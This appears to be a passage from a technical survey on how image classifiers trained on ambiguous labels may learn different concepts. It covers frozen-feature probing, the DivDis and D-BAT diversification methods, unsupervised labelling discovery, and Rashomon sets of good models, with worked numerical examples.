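The experiments in *Freeze then Train* show that ordinary training can make pretrained features worse. Ye and colleagues started from ImageNet networks and flipped some of the labels. On Dominoes images, training changed the accuracy after refitting by anything from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12, depending on which feature was noisier. On Waterbirds, where the background disagreed with 5% of the training labels, the worst-group figures were as follows. (They compare only two groups, one per background, so they don't match the earlier figures.)

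| Labels that contradict the bird | Features trained on Waterbirds | Frozen ImageNet features |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 93.1% |

Training the features improved accuracy slightly with clean labels but reduced it substantially with noisy ones, while accuracy with frozen features barely changed. The paper's remedy is to find the main directions of variation in the pretrained features without using labels, freeze them, and train only the remaining features. With a quarter of the features frozen, accuracy was 94.5% with clean labels and 92.4% with 10% label noise.

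A list of candidate concepts should therefore come from the features of a network that has not yet trained on the ambiguous labels, or at least from a copy of the features saved before that training. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that earlier layers are often far more useful than the last one on data unlike the training set. Classifiers trained on those layers without any data from the new setting often rivalled a last layer retrained with such data. A method that reads only the last layer may therefore miss concepts that the network holds in other layers.

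### Someone has to supply the exceptions

In 2023 LaBonte and colleagues reported that retraining the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the new data had the same imbalance as the training set, and called this a "free lunch". For a while this suggested that retraining might pick out the core feature without help. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the result in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. The evidence didn't support their first hypothesis, that training squeezes each class's features together around the majority examples and retraining on unseen data undoes the harm. The features had not collapsed in this way even after more than three times the usual training.

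They then varied the ratio of exceptions to ordinary examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the training data and the refitting data. For a fair comparison, they also trained ordinary networks on both sets combined. Refitting gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the training data. The earlier gains had mostly come from this better balance, which nobody had accounted for. On Waterbirds, for instance, the refitting images came from the validation set, which has a higher proportion of exceptions.

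Some methods work without group labels by giving extra weight to examples that the first network gets wrong. Hill and colleagues show that this also balances the groups, since those examples tend to be the exceptions. It would have no effect on the tank pictures, because the first network gets them all right.

To use last-layer retraining in the tank example, someone would have to collect and label dark pictures of tanks and bright pictures of empty forests. A person who knows to do that has already noticed that the original labels could refer to either tanks or brightness. Retraining can be used to select between concepts once the data separate them, but not to list the candidates. A concept can be *present* in a network, meaning that a probe will find it given the right labels, without being *proposed*, meaning that a method produces it without those labels.

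Kirichenko and colleagues also ran Waterbirds in reverse, with the background as the intended concept and the bird as the spurious one. When the training images include no exceptions, the two problems assign the same label to every image. The network for the reversed problem scored 92.7% on backgrounds with the birds removed, and the network for the original problem scored 94% on birds without backgrounds. Both concepts could be recovered, but nothing in the training data showed which one the labeller meant. A method that lists both without a balanced set has to fit several final layers at once and make them differ.

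## How are several different classifiers drawn from the same frozen features?

Training several classifiers from different random starting points usually gives much the same classifier each time. Lee et al. tried this on artificial data with three usable features, and each classifier relied on all three about equally. On Waterbirds without its exceptions, the better of two independently trained networks scored only 36% on the worst group. To get separate concepts, the training objective has to penalise the classifiers for being alike.

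### Two ways to penalise agreement

Since all the classifiers must reproduce the labels, the methods compare them on a set of unlabelled pictures. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, write the common objective for *K* classifiers as

*L(h₁) + … + L(h_K) + α × (average of A(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs)*.

Here *L(h)* is a classifier's loss on the labelled pictures, *A* measures how much two classifiers agree on the unlabelled ones, and *α* sets the weight of the penalty on agreement. Two well-known methods differ mainly in their choice of *A*.

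**DivDis**, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, uses mutual information, which measures how much one classifier's answer reveals about the other's. If each classifier answers "tank" on half the pictures and the two agree on a share *r* of them, the mutual information in bits is

*1 + r log₂ r + (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)*.

The mutual information between two classifiers' answers is zero when they agree on exactly half the pictures, and rises to 1 bit when they agree on all or none. Lee et al. chose it because a classifier and its opposite use the same feature even though they disagree on every picture. A further term keeps each classifier's share of positive answers near an expected value, since a classifier that labels everything "tank" would also have zero mutual information with any other.

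**D-BAT**, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, penalises agreement directly. If two classifiers give a picture probabilities *p₁* and *p₂* of being a tank, the penalty is

*−log( p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ )*.

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two classifiers' answers differ. If both give 0.9, the penalty is 1.71, and if one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, it falls to 0.20. D-BAT trains its classifiers one after another, so the first is an ordinary classifier and the second is trained to disagree with it. DivDis trains them all together, as separate final layers ("heads") on one shared network.

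DivDis trains its shared network along with the heads, and D-BAT trains a complete network for each classifier, so neither uses frozen features. One could apply the same penalties to linear probes on frozen features, but Pagliardini and colleagues avoid this because a classifier can't recover a feature that the encoder has already discarded. Their choice means training a network for each candidate, whereas a probe takes seconds to fit.

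Both DivDis and D-BAT can recover a concept that ordinary training misses. On Waterbirds without exceptions, Lee et al. report 82.4% accuracy on the worst group for the better of two DivDis heads. They chose that head with few extra labels by requesting them only where the heads disagreed most. With four such labels, DivDis did better than last-layer retraining with 128. On the Dominoes images of digits and vehicles, with the vehicle as the intended concept, D-BAT reached 73.3%, while ordinary training scored 50.0%, which is chance.

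### What counts as different depends on the unlabelled pictures

For the vehicle images, D-BAT's unlabelled set contained cars and trucks in new combinations with the digits. When Pagliardini and colleagues replaced these with other classes, such as frogs and cats, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0%. They also warn that a network can satisfy the objective without learning a new concept if the unlabelled pictures are easy to tell from the labelled ones, perhaps because they come from another camera. The network can then learn to recognise the camera and reverse the first classifier's answers on pictures from that camera.

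Benoit and colleagues found a subtler problem, which depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled pictures on which the two concepts disagree. They analysed a task with two continuous features, much like the tank table, where the classifiers are straight lines. They fixed the first classifier on the spurious feature and worked out what the second would be. For this they used a version of DivDis that trains one classifier at a time. In terms of tanks, with "bright" as the first classifier, their result is:

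| Unlabelled pictures | D-BAT's second classifier | DivDis's second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Only dark tanks and bright forests (mix rate 100%) | "tank" | a diagonal line, halfway between "tank" and "bright" |
| All four kinds equally (mix rate 50%) | "dark" | "tank" |

D-BAT trains the classifiers to disagree on every unlabelled picture. If half of those pictures are bright tanks and dark forests, like the training pictures, the classifiers can disagree on them only by contradicting the training labels, and they do so when the penalty for agreeing is large enough. DivDis trains the classifiers to disagree on half the unlabelled pictures, so it finds "tank" only when "tank" and "bright" disagree on half of them.

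The pattern also appeared with real images. On the digit and vehicle pictures, moving away from a method's best mix rate lowered its score by up to 30 percentage points, and tuning *α* or adding classifiers did not make up for the loss. The effect was much weaker on CelebA with hair colour and gender completely correlated in training. D-BAT scored 84.6% at a mix rate of 100% and 82.8% at 50%, while the sequential version of DivDis scored 84.8% and 86.1% at those rates. Both fell to about 74% at a mix rate of zero.

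A labeller can't look up the mix rate, because it depends on which concept is intended. Low rates are probably common, since things that appear together in the labelled pictures tend to appear together elsewhere. At a mix rate of 10%, "tank" and "bright" agree on 90% of pictures and share 0.53 bits of mutual information. DivDis would then favour another pair of classifiers that agree on only half of them, even if neither classifier means anything to a person.

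### Perpendicular directions

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, do work with frozen features, and their method needs no unlabelled pictures. It has three steps:

1. Find the direction in feature space that best predicts the labels.
2. Find the direction that best predicts them among those perpendicular to the first, and repeat until there are *d* directions.
3. Collect a few labelled pictures from the new setting, and fit a small probe that uses only the scores along these *d* directions.

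The final probe has *d* weights to learn per class instead of, say, 1,024. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on its extra error with two main terms. The first is the length of the part of the ideal weight vector that lies outside the *d* directions. The second grows as *√(d/M)*, where *M* is the number of new labelled pictures. Going from 1,024 directions to 4 makes the second term 16 times smaller, but this helps only if the four directions cover what the new setting requires.

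On six datasets the method matched or beat ordinary probing of the full features, and Chen and colleagues reported gains of 5–15% when new labels were scarce. With one labelled picture per class, accuracy rose from 87.1% to 91.2% on Living17, a set of animal photographs, and from 17.5% to 20.2% on satellite images. With five per class, the gains shrank to 0.4 and 2.1 points. A single direction was often enough when the new pictures resembled the old ones, but the probe needed many more when the pictures came from groups that break the usual correlation. Chen and colleagues chose the number of directions, *d*, using a validation set from the new setting, so the method used more labels than the one or five per class counted here.

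Requiring directions to be perpendicular doesn't guarantee that they stand for different concepts. In the earlier tank probe, one feature is ±1 for tanks and another is ±5 for brightness. The best first direction is one part tank to five parts brightness. The perpendicular direction is five parts tank to minus one part brightness, so a bright tank scores 5 × 1 − 1 × 5 = 0, and a dark forest also scores 0. The second direction therefore can't distinguish the labels, although "tank" fits them perfectly.

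"Tank" is still a combination of the two directions, so a probe could find it from a few labelled dark tanks. In real data, variation within each class can also make the later directions somewhat predictive. But candidates are built by combining the directions, and a person shown one direction at a time might not recognise any concept.

### Labellings found without any labels

A more direct way to learn which concepts a model has would be to find which ways of dividing a set of unlabelled pictures its features favour. Three papers have searched for such labellings, with rather different results.

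Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022), in *Task Discovery*, scored a labelling by training two networks on it from different random starting points and measuring how often they agreed on new pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, random labels gave agreement not far above chance, while dividing the classes into two groups of five gave high agreement. They then searched for other high-scoring labellings that were unlike one another and found 32 with agreement of around 0.85, comparable to that of the splits based on human-labelled classes. Any two of the 32 matched on only about 51% of pictures.

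Most of the human labellings were not close to any that the search found. Some of the discovered labellings seemed to separate blue pictures from orange ones. Atanov and colleagues also constructed a labelling that depends only on how green one particular pixel is. Networks learned it with 96% accuracy, but a person looking at the two groups would see no pattern.

Labellings like these can produce the tank problem in an ordinary dataset. Atanov and colleagues labelled CelebA pictures using the output of a randomly initialised network. They then selected training pictures on which this labelling matched the blond-hair label, and test pictures on which the two conflicted. Accuracy on hair colour fell to 42%, from 94% with a random split.

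These networks had no pretraining. Atanov and colleagues also based the search on features from SimCLR, a method that trains a network to ignore changes such as shifts in colour. The resulting labellings looked more like human categories, and one picked out vehicles against various backgrounds.

*The Pursuit of Human Labeling* (Gadetsky and Brbić, 2023) introduces HUME, a method that looks for a labelling that linear classifiers can learn in two different pretrained feature spaces. One comes from a network trained without labels on the dataset itself, and the other from a large pretrained model. The reasoning is that a quirk of one network is unlikely to recur in another, whereas human categories should be easy to separate in both. On CIFAR-10, the error that HUME minimises had a correlation of 0.93 with a labelling's distance from the human one.

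TURTLE, the successor by Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić (2024), in *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer*, dispenses with the network trained on the dataset. It searches for the labelling that linear classifiers can separate with the widest margins in the frozen features of one or more pretrained models. A penalty stops it from putting every picture in one class, which would otherwise win. Gadetsky and colleagues tested it on 26 datasets, pairing each group it found with a human class in whatever way gave the most matches:

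- On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it matched the human label for 72.9% of pictures, using features from CLIP and DINOv2, a model trained on images alone.
- With CLIP features only, it came within 3 points of a probe trained on all the labels on 5 of the 26 datasets.
- With a smaller CLIP model and DINOv2, it matched 99.7% of labels for flower species and 95.5% for types of land in satellite images, but 57.0% for textures, 32.6% for car models and 25.3% for aircraft.

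The match with human categories ranges from nearly perfect to poor, and it tends to be better where the features are better. On ImageNet, across pairs of feature spaces from seven models, TURTLE's accuracy correlated at 0.74 with the accuracy of probes trained on the labels. DINOv2 dates from 2023, so newer encoders may well do better.

These good results are less encouraging for listing candidate concepts than they look. TURTLE is told the number of classes, and most of these datasets were assembled around the classes it was supposed to find. It also returns only one labelling, although a set of photographs can be divided in many reasonable ways. On the tank pictures, the labelling with the widest margin would probably separate bright pictures from dark ones, because brightness changes the features five times as much. An engineer could ask for several labellings that agree with the given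 labels but differ from one another, but this would be the same objective that DivDis and D-BAT use.

### Diverse candidates can all be useless

According to Proposition 2 of Benoit and colleagues, for *m* unlabelled inputs with two possible labels, there are 2*m* − 1 hypotheses that are each right on at most half the inputs, and any two of them agree on at most half.

Suppose there are four unlabelled pictures and all show tanks, so that the true labelling is 1111. The seven hypotheses are

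0000, 1010, 0101, 1100, 0011, 1001 and 0110.

The labelling 0000 is wrong about every picture, and each of the other six is right about two. Any two of the seven agree on two pictures or on none, so they meet the proposition's diversity requirement. Even someone who could pick the best of them would do no better than tossing a coin. With 1,024 pictures there can be 2,047 such labellings.

The proof takes the hypotheses from a Hadamard code, a set of strings of 0s and 1s any two of which differ in at least half their positions. Such codes exist only when *m* is 1, 2 or a multiple of 4, and the proposition is false for some other values. For example, with three pictures it requires five hypotheses besides the true labelling, but only three are possible. This is a small flaw, since one can add or drop a few pictures.

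The proposition shows that a useless set exists, but not that training would produce one. Benoit and colleagues measured the agreement score from *Task Discovery* for the classifiers that DivDis and D-BAT find, and it was about as high as for human labellings. Training therefore favours orderly hypotheses over arbitrary ones. But on CIFAR-10, without pretraining, these hypotheses were right only 57–60% of the time, where chance is 50%.

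### Where the useful candidates come from

If diversity alone isn't enough, the network and its pretraining must supply the rest. Benoit and colleagues tested this by running both methods from ten starting points. The table gives some of their worst-group results on the version of Waterbirds without exceptions. All the pretraining used ImageNet pictures. A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of patches.

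| Starting network | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained without labels (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| Vision transformer, no pretraining | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels (DINO) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |
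| Vision transformer, pretrained with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |

With the second-best starting network, D-BAT scored about 10 points lower than with the best, and DivDis about 21 points lower. On Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 kinds of household and office object, the gaps were 17 and 15 points, and the vision transformer pretrained with labels worked best for both methods. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of which network would work. The figures are averages of three runs, and some varied by 10 points or more. The 70.5% is well below the 82.4% that Lee et al. reported, perhaps because Benoit and colleagues used another version of the dataset and did not randomly alter the training images.

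The ResNet-50 rows show that pretraining and the penalty for agreement both matter. Without pretraining, the penalty raised accuracy from 8.6% to 25.0% at most. Supervised pretraining without the penalty gave 30.1%, and using both gave about 70%. This suggests that the usable hypotheses come from the pretrained model's bias and that the penalty only selects among them. As in the last-layer experiments, a network pretrained on ImageNet already had features for birds, and the penalty steered one classifier away from the background and towards those features.

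Because these networks kept training, some of the bird features could in principle have developed during the task. This can't happen when the features are frozen.

The architecture also has a bias of its own, and Benoit and colleagues built an experiment in which changing only the unlabelled pictures reversed which architecture succeeded. The intended labelling divided CIFAR-10's classes into two groups of five. They added two spurious labellings found by *Task Discovery*. One was easy to learn for a multilayer perceptron, a plain network with no built-in assumptions about images, and the other for ResNet-18, a convolutional network. All three labellings agreed on every training picture. D-BAT then gave these accuracies:

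| Unlabelled pictures | Perceptron | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended labelling is the opposite of the perceptron's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Intended labelling is the opposite of ResNet-18's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

In each row, the intended labelling was unrelated to the other network's spurious one. D-BAT's first classifier learns whichever labelling its architecture favours, and the second has to disagree with it. This disagreement produces the right concept when the intended labelling happens to be the opposite of the first classifier's, but otherwise barely helps. The case is artificial, but it means nobody can choose the best architecture from the training set alone.

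Adding classifiers did not make up for a worse pretrained network when Benoit and colleagues raised the number from two to five, using the second-best network for each method and dataset. On Waterbirds, D-BAT's best classifier stayed at 57.1%, because the third, fourth and fifth scored only about 45% each, and DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%. On Office-Home, D-BAT gained less than a point and DivDis lost almost three. With up to 64 classifiers on Waterbirds, DivDis became worse. Benoit and colleagues suspect that training no longer minimises the penalty properly beyond about eight classifiers, because the penalty is averaged over every pair, so a better objective might make additional classifiers more useful. With the present objectives, switching to a different pretrained model is more likely to supply a missing concept than training more classifiers.

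## How much do equally accurate classifiers on frozen features disagree?

DivDis and D-BAT produce a few classifiers but don't show how many others would fit the labels equally well. For linear probes on frozen features, a short formula approximately describes all the good probes. It gives the range of scores they assign to a new picture, with no need to train a second probe. If the range runs from "no tank" to "tank", the labels don't determine how to classify that picture.

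### Rashomon sets

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, coined the term *Rashomon effect* for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from a Japanese film in which four witnesses to an incident report the same facts in court but tell very different stories about them. Breiman's simplest example is a regression that may use only five of 30 available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting models usually come within 1% of the lowest error but differ in which variables appear to matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

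The *Rashomon set* makes this precise. Take a class of models *F*, a loss *L* whose lowest value in the class is *L₀*, and a tolerance *ε*. The set is

*R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L₀ + ε }*.

This set is the version space when the loss counts errors on the labelled pictures, some model makes no errors, and *ε* is zero. If *ε* is positive, the set also includes models that are slightly worse than the best.

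*Predictive multiplicity* means that members of the set disagree on individual inputs. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, credit Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) with two measures of it:

- *Ambiguity* is the share of inputs *x* for which some *f* and *g* in *R(ε)* have *f(x) ≠ g(x)*.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if someone replaced the current model with one other member of the set.

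For the four rules that fit the tank labels, ambiguity equals the mix rate. If 10% of new pictures show dark tanks or bright forests, the rules disagree on those pictures and agree on the rest.

### All the good probes at once

A logistic probe converts its score *w · x* into a probability, *1/(1 + e^(−w·x))*. With labels *yᵢ* of +1 or −1, and leaving out the offset, training minimises

*L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + (λ/2)|w|²*.

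The last term penalises large weights. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) notes that the Rashomon set of such a model is convex but has no exact formula, and approximates it with an ellipsoid fitted to sampled models. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) starts from the curvature of the loss instead. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to image classifiers.

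Let *w₀* be the best probe. The slope of the loss is zero there, so for nearby weights

*L(w) ≈ L(w₀) + ½ (w − w₀)ᵀ H (w − w₀)*.

The matrix *H* holds the curvature of the loss in every direction. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the best probe gives to example *i*, then

*H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI*.

A probe is in the Rashomon set when its extra loss is at most *ε*, which means

*(w − w₀)ᵀ H (w − w₀) ≤ 2ε*.

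This is an ellipsoid centred on the best probe. It is long in directions where the loss curves gently, because the weights can move a long way there with little increase in loss.

To find the range of scores for a new input *x*, rescale the axes so that the ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius *√(2ε)*. The matching rescaling turns *x* into a vector of length *√(xᵀH⁻¹x)*. The dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so the scores run over

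*w₀ · x ± √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x)*.

*ElliCE* (2026) uses the lower end of this range to find changes to an applicant's data that would reverse a decision under every good model. It also explains that the penalty is needed because *H* can otherwise have zero curvature in directions along which the training data never varied, which would make the range there unlimited. Setting *λ* above zero makes the curvature positive in every direction.

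### A worked example

Suppose there are 20 labelled pictures and two features, one for tanks and one for brightness. Both are +1 on every tank picture and −1 on every other picture. Let *λ* be 2 and *ε* be 0.5.

By symmetry, the best probe gives both features the same weight. The sum of the two weights, *s*, is also the score of a bright tank. The loss is 20 log(1 + e⁻ˢ) + *s*²/2, which is lowest where *s*(1 + eˢ) = 20, so *s* is about 2.13 and the predicted probability is about 0.894. The data therefore add 20 × 0.894 × 0.106, or about 1.90, to every entry of the curvature matrix, and the penalty adds 2 to each diagonal entry. The matrix has 3.90 on its diagonal and 1.90 elsewhere. Its curvature is 5.80 along (1, 1), the only direction in which the data varied, and 2 along (1, −1).

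| New picture | Features | Scores of the good probes | Probability of "tank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright tank | (1, 1) | 2.13 ± 0.59 | 82% to 94% |
| Dark tank | (1, −1) | 0 ± 1.0 | 27% to 73% |

The good probes all classify a bright tank as a tank, but they disagree about a dark one. The approximation is close to the exact ranges, which are 1.57 to 2.75 for the bright tank and −1 to 1 for the dark tank.

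Now add a third feature, perhaps for snow, that was zero in every training picture. The best probe gives it no weight. But the data say nothing against giving it some, so the curvature in that direction is just the penalty's 2. A bright tank with a snow value of *t* scores

*2.13 ± √(0.34 + t²/2)*.

At *t* = 4 this is 2.13 ± 2.89, and the good probes disagree about whether the picture shows a tank, as they do whenever *t* exceeds about 2.9. "Snow" is not a plausible meaning of the labels, since none of the labelled pictures contained any. The picture is only unfamiliar, but the formula gives it a wide range, just as it does for the dark tank.

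Refitting a probe on each feature separately would distinguish the two cases here, because "tank" and "bright" can each reproduce the labels alone and "snow" can't. This is harder with real features. If there are 20 examples and 768 features, the examples have no component in at least 748 directions, and almost any new picture has some component in them. If that component has length *r*, the picture's scores vary by at least *r√(2ε/λ)* either way. A wide range of scores is therefore weak evidence of concept ambiguity unless someone also checks that the disagreement comes from features that fit the labels.

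### Good probes can agree and still leave a concept out

The Rashomon set in this example contains neither a pure "tank" probe nor a pure "bright" probe. The two members that disagree most about the dark tank each have weights of about 1.56 and 0.56, one with the larger weight on tanks and the other with the larger weight on brightness. The best probe that uses tanks alone gets all 20 pictures right, but its loss is 6.24 and the lowest possible is 4.51, so the set would include it only if the tolerance were at least 1.72. The penalty is smaller for small weights on two matching features than for a large weight on one, so it favours mixtures of the two concepts.

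Features of unequal size cause a worse problem. In the earlier tank probe, the tank feature was ±1 and the brightness feature ±5. With the same penalty and tolerance, a dark tank scores about −3.8 ± 2.0. All the good probes give it a clearly negative score, so a measure of predictive multiplicity would show no disagreement, although "tank" fits every label as well as before. The loss would have to rise from 0.98 to 3.19 before any probe put the dark tank on the boundary.

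Someone who knew which two features mattered could rescale them to the same size and recover the split, but the labeller doesn't know which two they are. Agreement among the good probes therefore shows that the labels and the penalty together determine the answer, and in this case the penalty has more influence than the labels.

### Retraining samples only part of the set

A common way to look for disagreement is to train the same kind of model many times with different random seeds. This finds none for a penalised logistic probe, because the probe has exactly one best solution and every seed reaches it if training runs to completion. The repeated runs then agree about dark tanks even when other probes in the Rashomon set disagree about them.

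Whole neural networks have many solutions, but nobody can list them all. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) calls enumerating a Rashomon set generally intractable, and divides existing methods into those that enumerate the set, sample from it, or search it for models with a desired property. Some simple model classes have Rashomon sets that can be described completely. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) mentions sparse decision trees, and also linear models, whose Rashomon set is an ellipsoid around the least-squares solution. A network's Rashomon set is usually uncountable because its weights vary continuously. No single ellipsoid can describe the set, because the network's loss is not convex.

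A complete list would also be extremely repetitive. Reordering the 256 units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs, and the units can be ordered in more than 10⁵⁰⁶ ways. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out more generally, in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, that networks with different weights often compute nearly the same function.

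Apicella and colleagues studied which models retraining produces by varying one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. For each source, they trained pools of 100 networks and kept those whose accuracy was within a set tolerance of the pool's best. The tolerances ranged from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

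On three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights usually left the fewest models within the tolerance, but these models disagreed the most. Changing the order of the examples or the dropout left more models, which mostly gave the same answers. So the number of good models is an unreliable guide to how much they disagree. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy was about 86% and varied by less than half a point between runs. Ambiguity still reached about 50%, though a picture counts as ambiguous if just one network among as many as 100 disagrees.

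The networks could also predict the same class from different features. Apicella and colleagues compared only networks that had predicted the same class, using attribution methods, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. On the tabular data, networks with different starting weights shared the fewest important features. The differences between the sources of randomness were smaller on images, but the image and tabular experiments used different architectures, so the reason is unclear.

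A small set of models may be enough if the models differ sufficiently. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) compared small sets of models with an enumeration of roughly two million decision trees. Some of the small sets, made diverse by varying both the data and the models' settings, closely approximated the ambiguity of the whole enumeration. Benoit and colleagues similarly found that DivDis and D-BAT gained little from additional classifiers.

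### Noise or a different concept?

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures and no built-in confound like the one between tanks and lighting, so much of the disagreement there is probably about pictures that are hard to classify. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that when medical models are equally valid, what some patients are told can depend on the random seed. This is a serious problem for those patients, but it doesn't mean the models have learned different concepts of the disease.

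Part of this noise comes from how the networks' final layers are trained. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) removed the final layers of ImageNet networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs, and fitted new linear probes on the frozen features. The probes were less accurate than the original classifiers but agreed with one another more often. Disagreement among probes on frozen features is therefore better evidence of concept ambiguity than disagreement among fully retrained networks, because less of it is accidental.

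More labels of the same kind help to distinguish noise from ambiguity. In the worked example, increasing the number of pictures from 20 to 2,000 raises the score of a bright tank from 2.13 ± 0.59 to about 5.83 ± 0.38. The score of a dark tank stays at 0 ± 1.0, because none of the extra pictures separates tanks from brightness. Adding three labelled dark tanks would make all the good probes classify dark tanks correctly.

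Held-out labels give another check. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) examines an algorithm by Roth and Tolbert, which takes two accurate models that disagree and updates them until they approximately agree on nearly all inputs, without making either less accurate. Haghighat and colleagues developed a practical version:

1. Find the two models that disagree most on a held-out set.
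2. Collect the held-out examples on which they differ in the same direction.
3. Use the labels to see which model does worse on those examples.
4. Correct that model there, and keep the correction only if it improves the predictions.
5. Apply the correction to new inputs on which the same two models disagree in the same way.

This often brought disagreement close to zero. The procedure can't start on the tank pictures, because a model that has learned "tank" and one that has learned "bright" give the same label to every held-out picture from the same source. "Nearly all inputs" means nearly all inputs from the data source, and this source produces no dark tanks.

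If two models disagree on pictures that have held-out labels, the labels can usually show which model is wrong. If they disagree only on combinations that never occur in the labelled data, a person has to look at the pictures, because the models may have learned different concepts or the combinations may just be unfamiliar to them. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* also found that disagreement falls as accuracy rises, but for the tank classifier, agreement would be no more reassuring than the perfect score in the vault test.

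### Sets that a person can inspect

An ellipsoid of weights does not list the concepts that the classifiers in it use. Some researchers have built Rashomon sets for models with interpretable parts, so that a person can see what each member relies on.

Donnelly and colleagues used *prototype networks*, which classify an image by comparing its parts with stored examples, such as a patch showing a particular kind of wing. They froze the network and its prototypes, so only the final linear layer could change. The Rashomon set is then approximately an ellipsoid, as it is for a probe.

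With ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, a full final layer has 400,000 weights, and its curvature matrix has 160 billion entries, which take up 640 gigabytes at four bytes each. Donnelly and colleagues let each prototype count only towards its own species, which reduces the matrix to four million entries, or 16 megabytes. Their paper gives these sizes as eight times larger, apparently because it counts bits as bytes.

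A user who dislikes a prototype can ask for a model without it. The models in the ellipsoid that give the prototype zero weight form a flat slice. If the slice is empty, every good model needs the prototype, and the program reports this. Otherwise the slice is a smaller ellipsoid, and the user can remove more prototypes in the same way. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked quite different. Computing the set of good models took less than 20 minutes for each of the 18 combinations of dataset and network, and test accuracy held up as the program removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes.

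Whether this test finds that the labels need a concept depends on the tolerance. In the worked example with equal features, every good probe uses both brightness and tanks when the tolerance is 0.5. The method would therefore report both as essential, although either alone classifies every picture correctly. The guarantee also covers only performance on the training set, so it may not hold for unusual combinations.

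Feng and colleagues argue that changing only the final layer is too limited, because every member then shares the same flawed concept detectors. They work with *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict named concepts, such as "stripes" or "paws", and then predict the class from those. A *Rashomon slice* is a small set of such models that are all accurate and differ as much as possible in their concept predictions. (It is unrelated to the flat slices through an ellipsoid.)

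The models share one frozen pretrained network, and each adds its own small trainable modules inside it. Training minimises the worst model's errors on classes and on concepts, while penalising similarity between the models' concept predictions for the same image. Unlike DivDis, the method doesn't train the models to give different final answers.

To compare methods, Feng and colleagues trained ten models with each and kept those within the tolerance. They took the ten most influential concepts of each model and counted how many different concepts appeared in total:

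| Dataset | Rashomon slice | Different random starts | Varied dropout | Ensemble with varied final layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (AwA2) | 59 | 43 | 19 | 33 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 61 | 36 | 14 | 19 |
| Birds (CUB) | 63 | 51 | no good models | no good models |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 57 | 36 | no good models | no good models |
| Faces (CelebA) | 6 | 6 | 6 | no good models |

The slice used the most concepts wherever the dataset allowed it. The face dataset came with only six concepts, so greater diversity could not raise the count above six. Feng and colleagues call the number of concepts the models use "concept coverage", but those concepts may not include the one a labeller intended.

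In Feng and colleagues' beaver example, one model relied largely on the fact that beavers don't fly, eat meat, have stripes or live in the desert. Another relied partly on their chewing teeth and small size. A third gave most weight to the absence of hands and also used "jungle", which Feng and colleagues count as spurious. A user who objects to such a concept can choose another model from the slice without retraining.

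These two models are different concept hypotheses only if they would treat some animal outside the dataset differently. A capybara doesn't fly, eat meat, have stripes or live in the desert, so the first model might classify it as a beaver, while the second might give that label a lower score because a capybara isn't small. If no such animal ever turned up, the models would be different ways of computing the same rule. The published tests use images of the same classes as the training set, so they show that the models' reasoning varies but not how the models would classify anything outside those classes.

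The named concepts in these models come from human annotators or an earlier automatic search. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a method for finding concepts without names or concept labels. The method samples many models that fit the data, discards the inaccurate ones, and picks a small, varied subset for an expert to choose from. If the expert recognises one concept as sensible, the method can hold it fixed and propose others that work with it.

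Brown and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset of six clusters of points, with seven known valid combinations of concepts. The best selection rules start with a random proposal and repeatedly add the one least like those already chosen. Among 20 proposals, they found six of the seven combinations. Grouping the same samples into 20 clusters and taking the proposal nearest each centre found only one. Brown and colleagues suspect that some of these centres fall between two real concepts.

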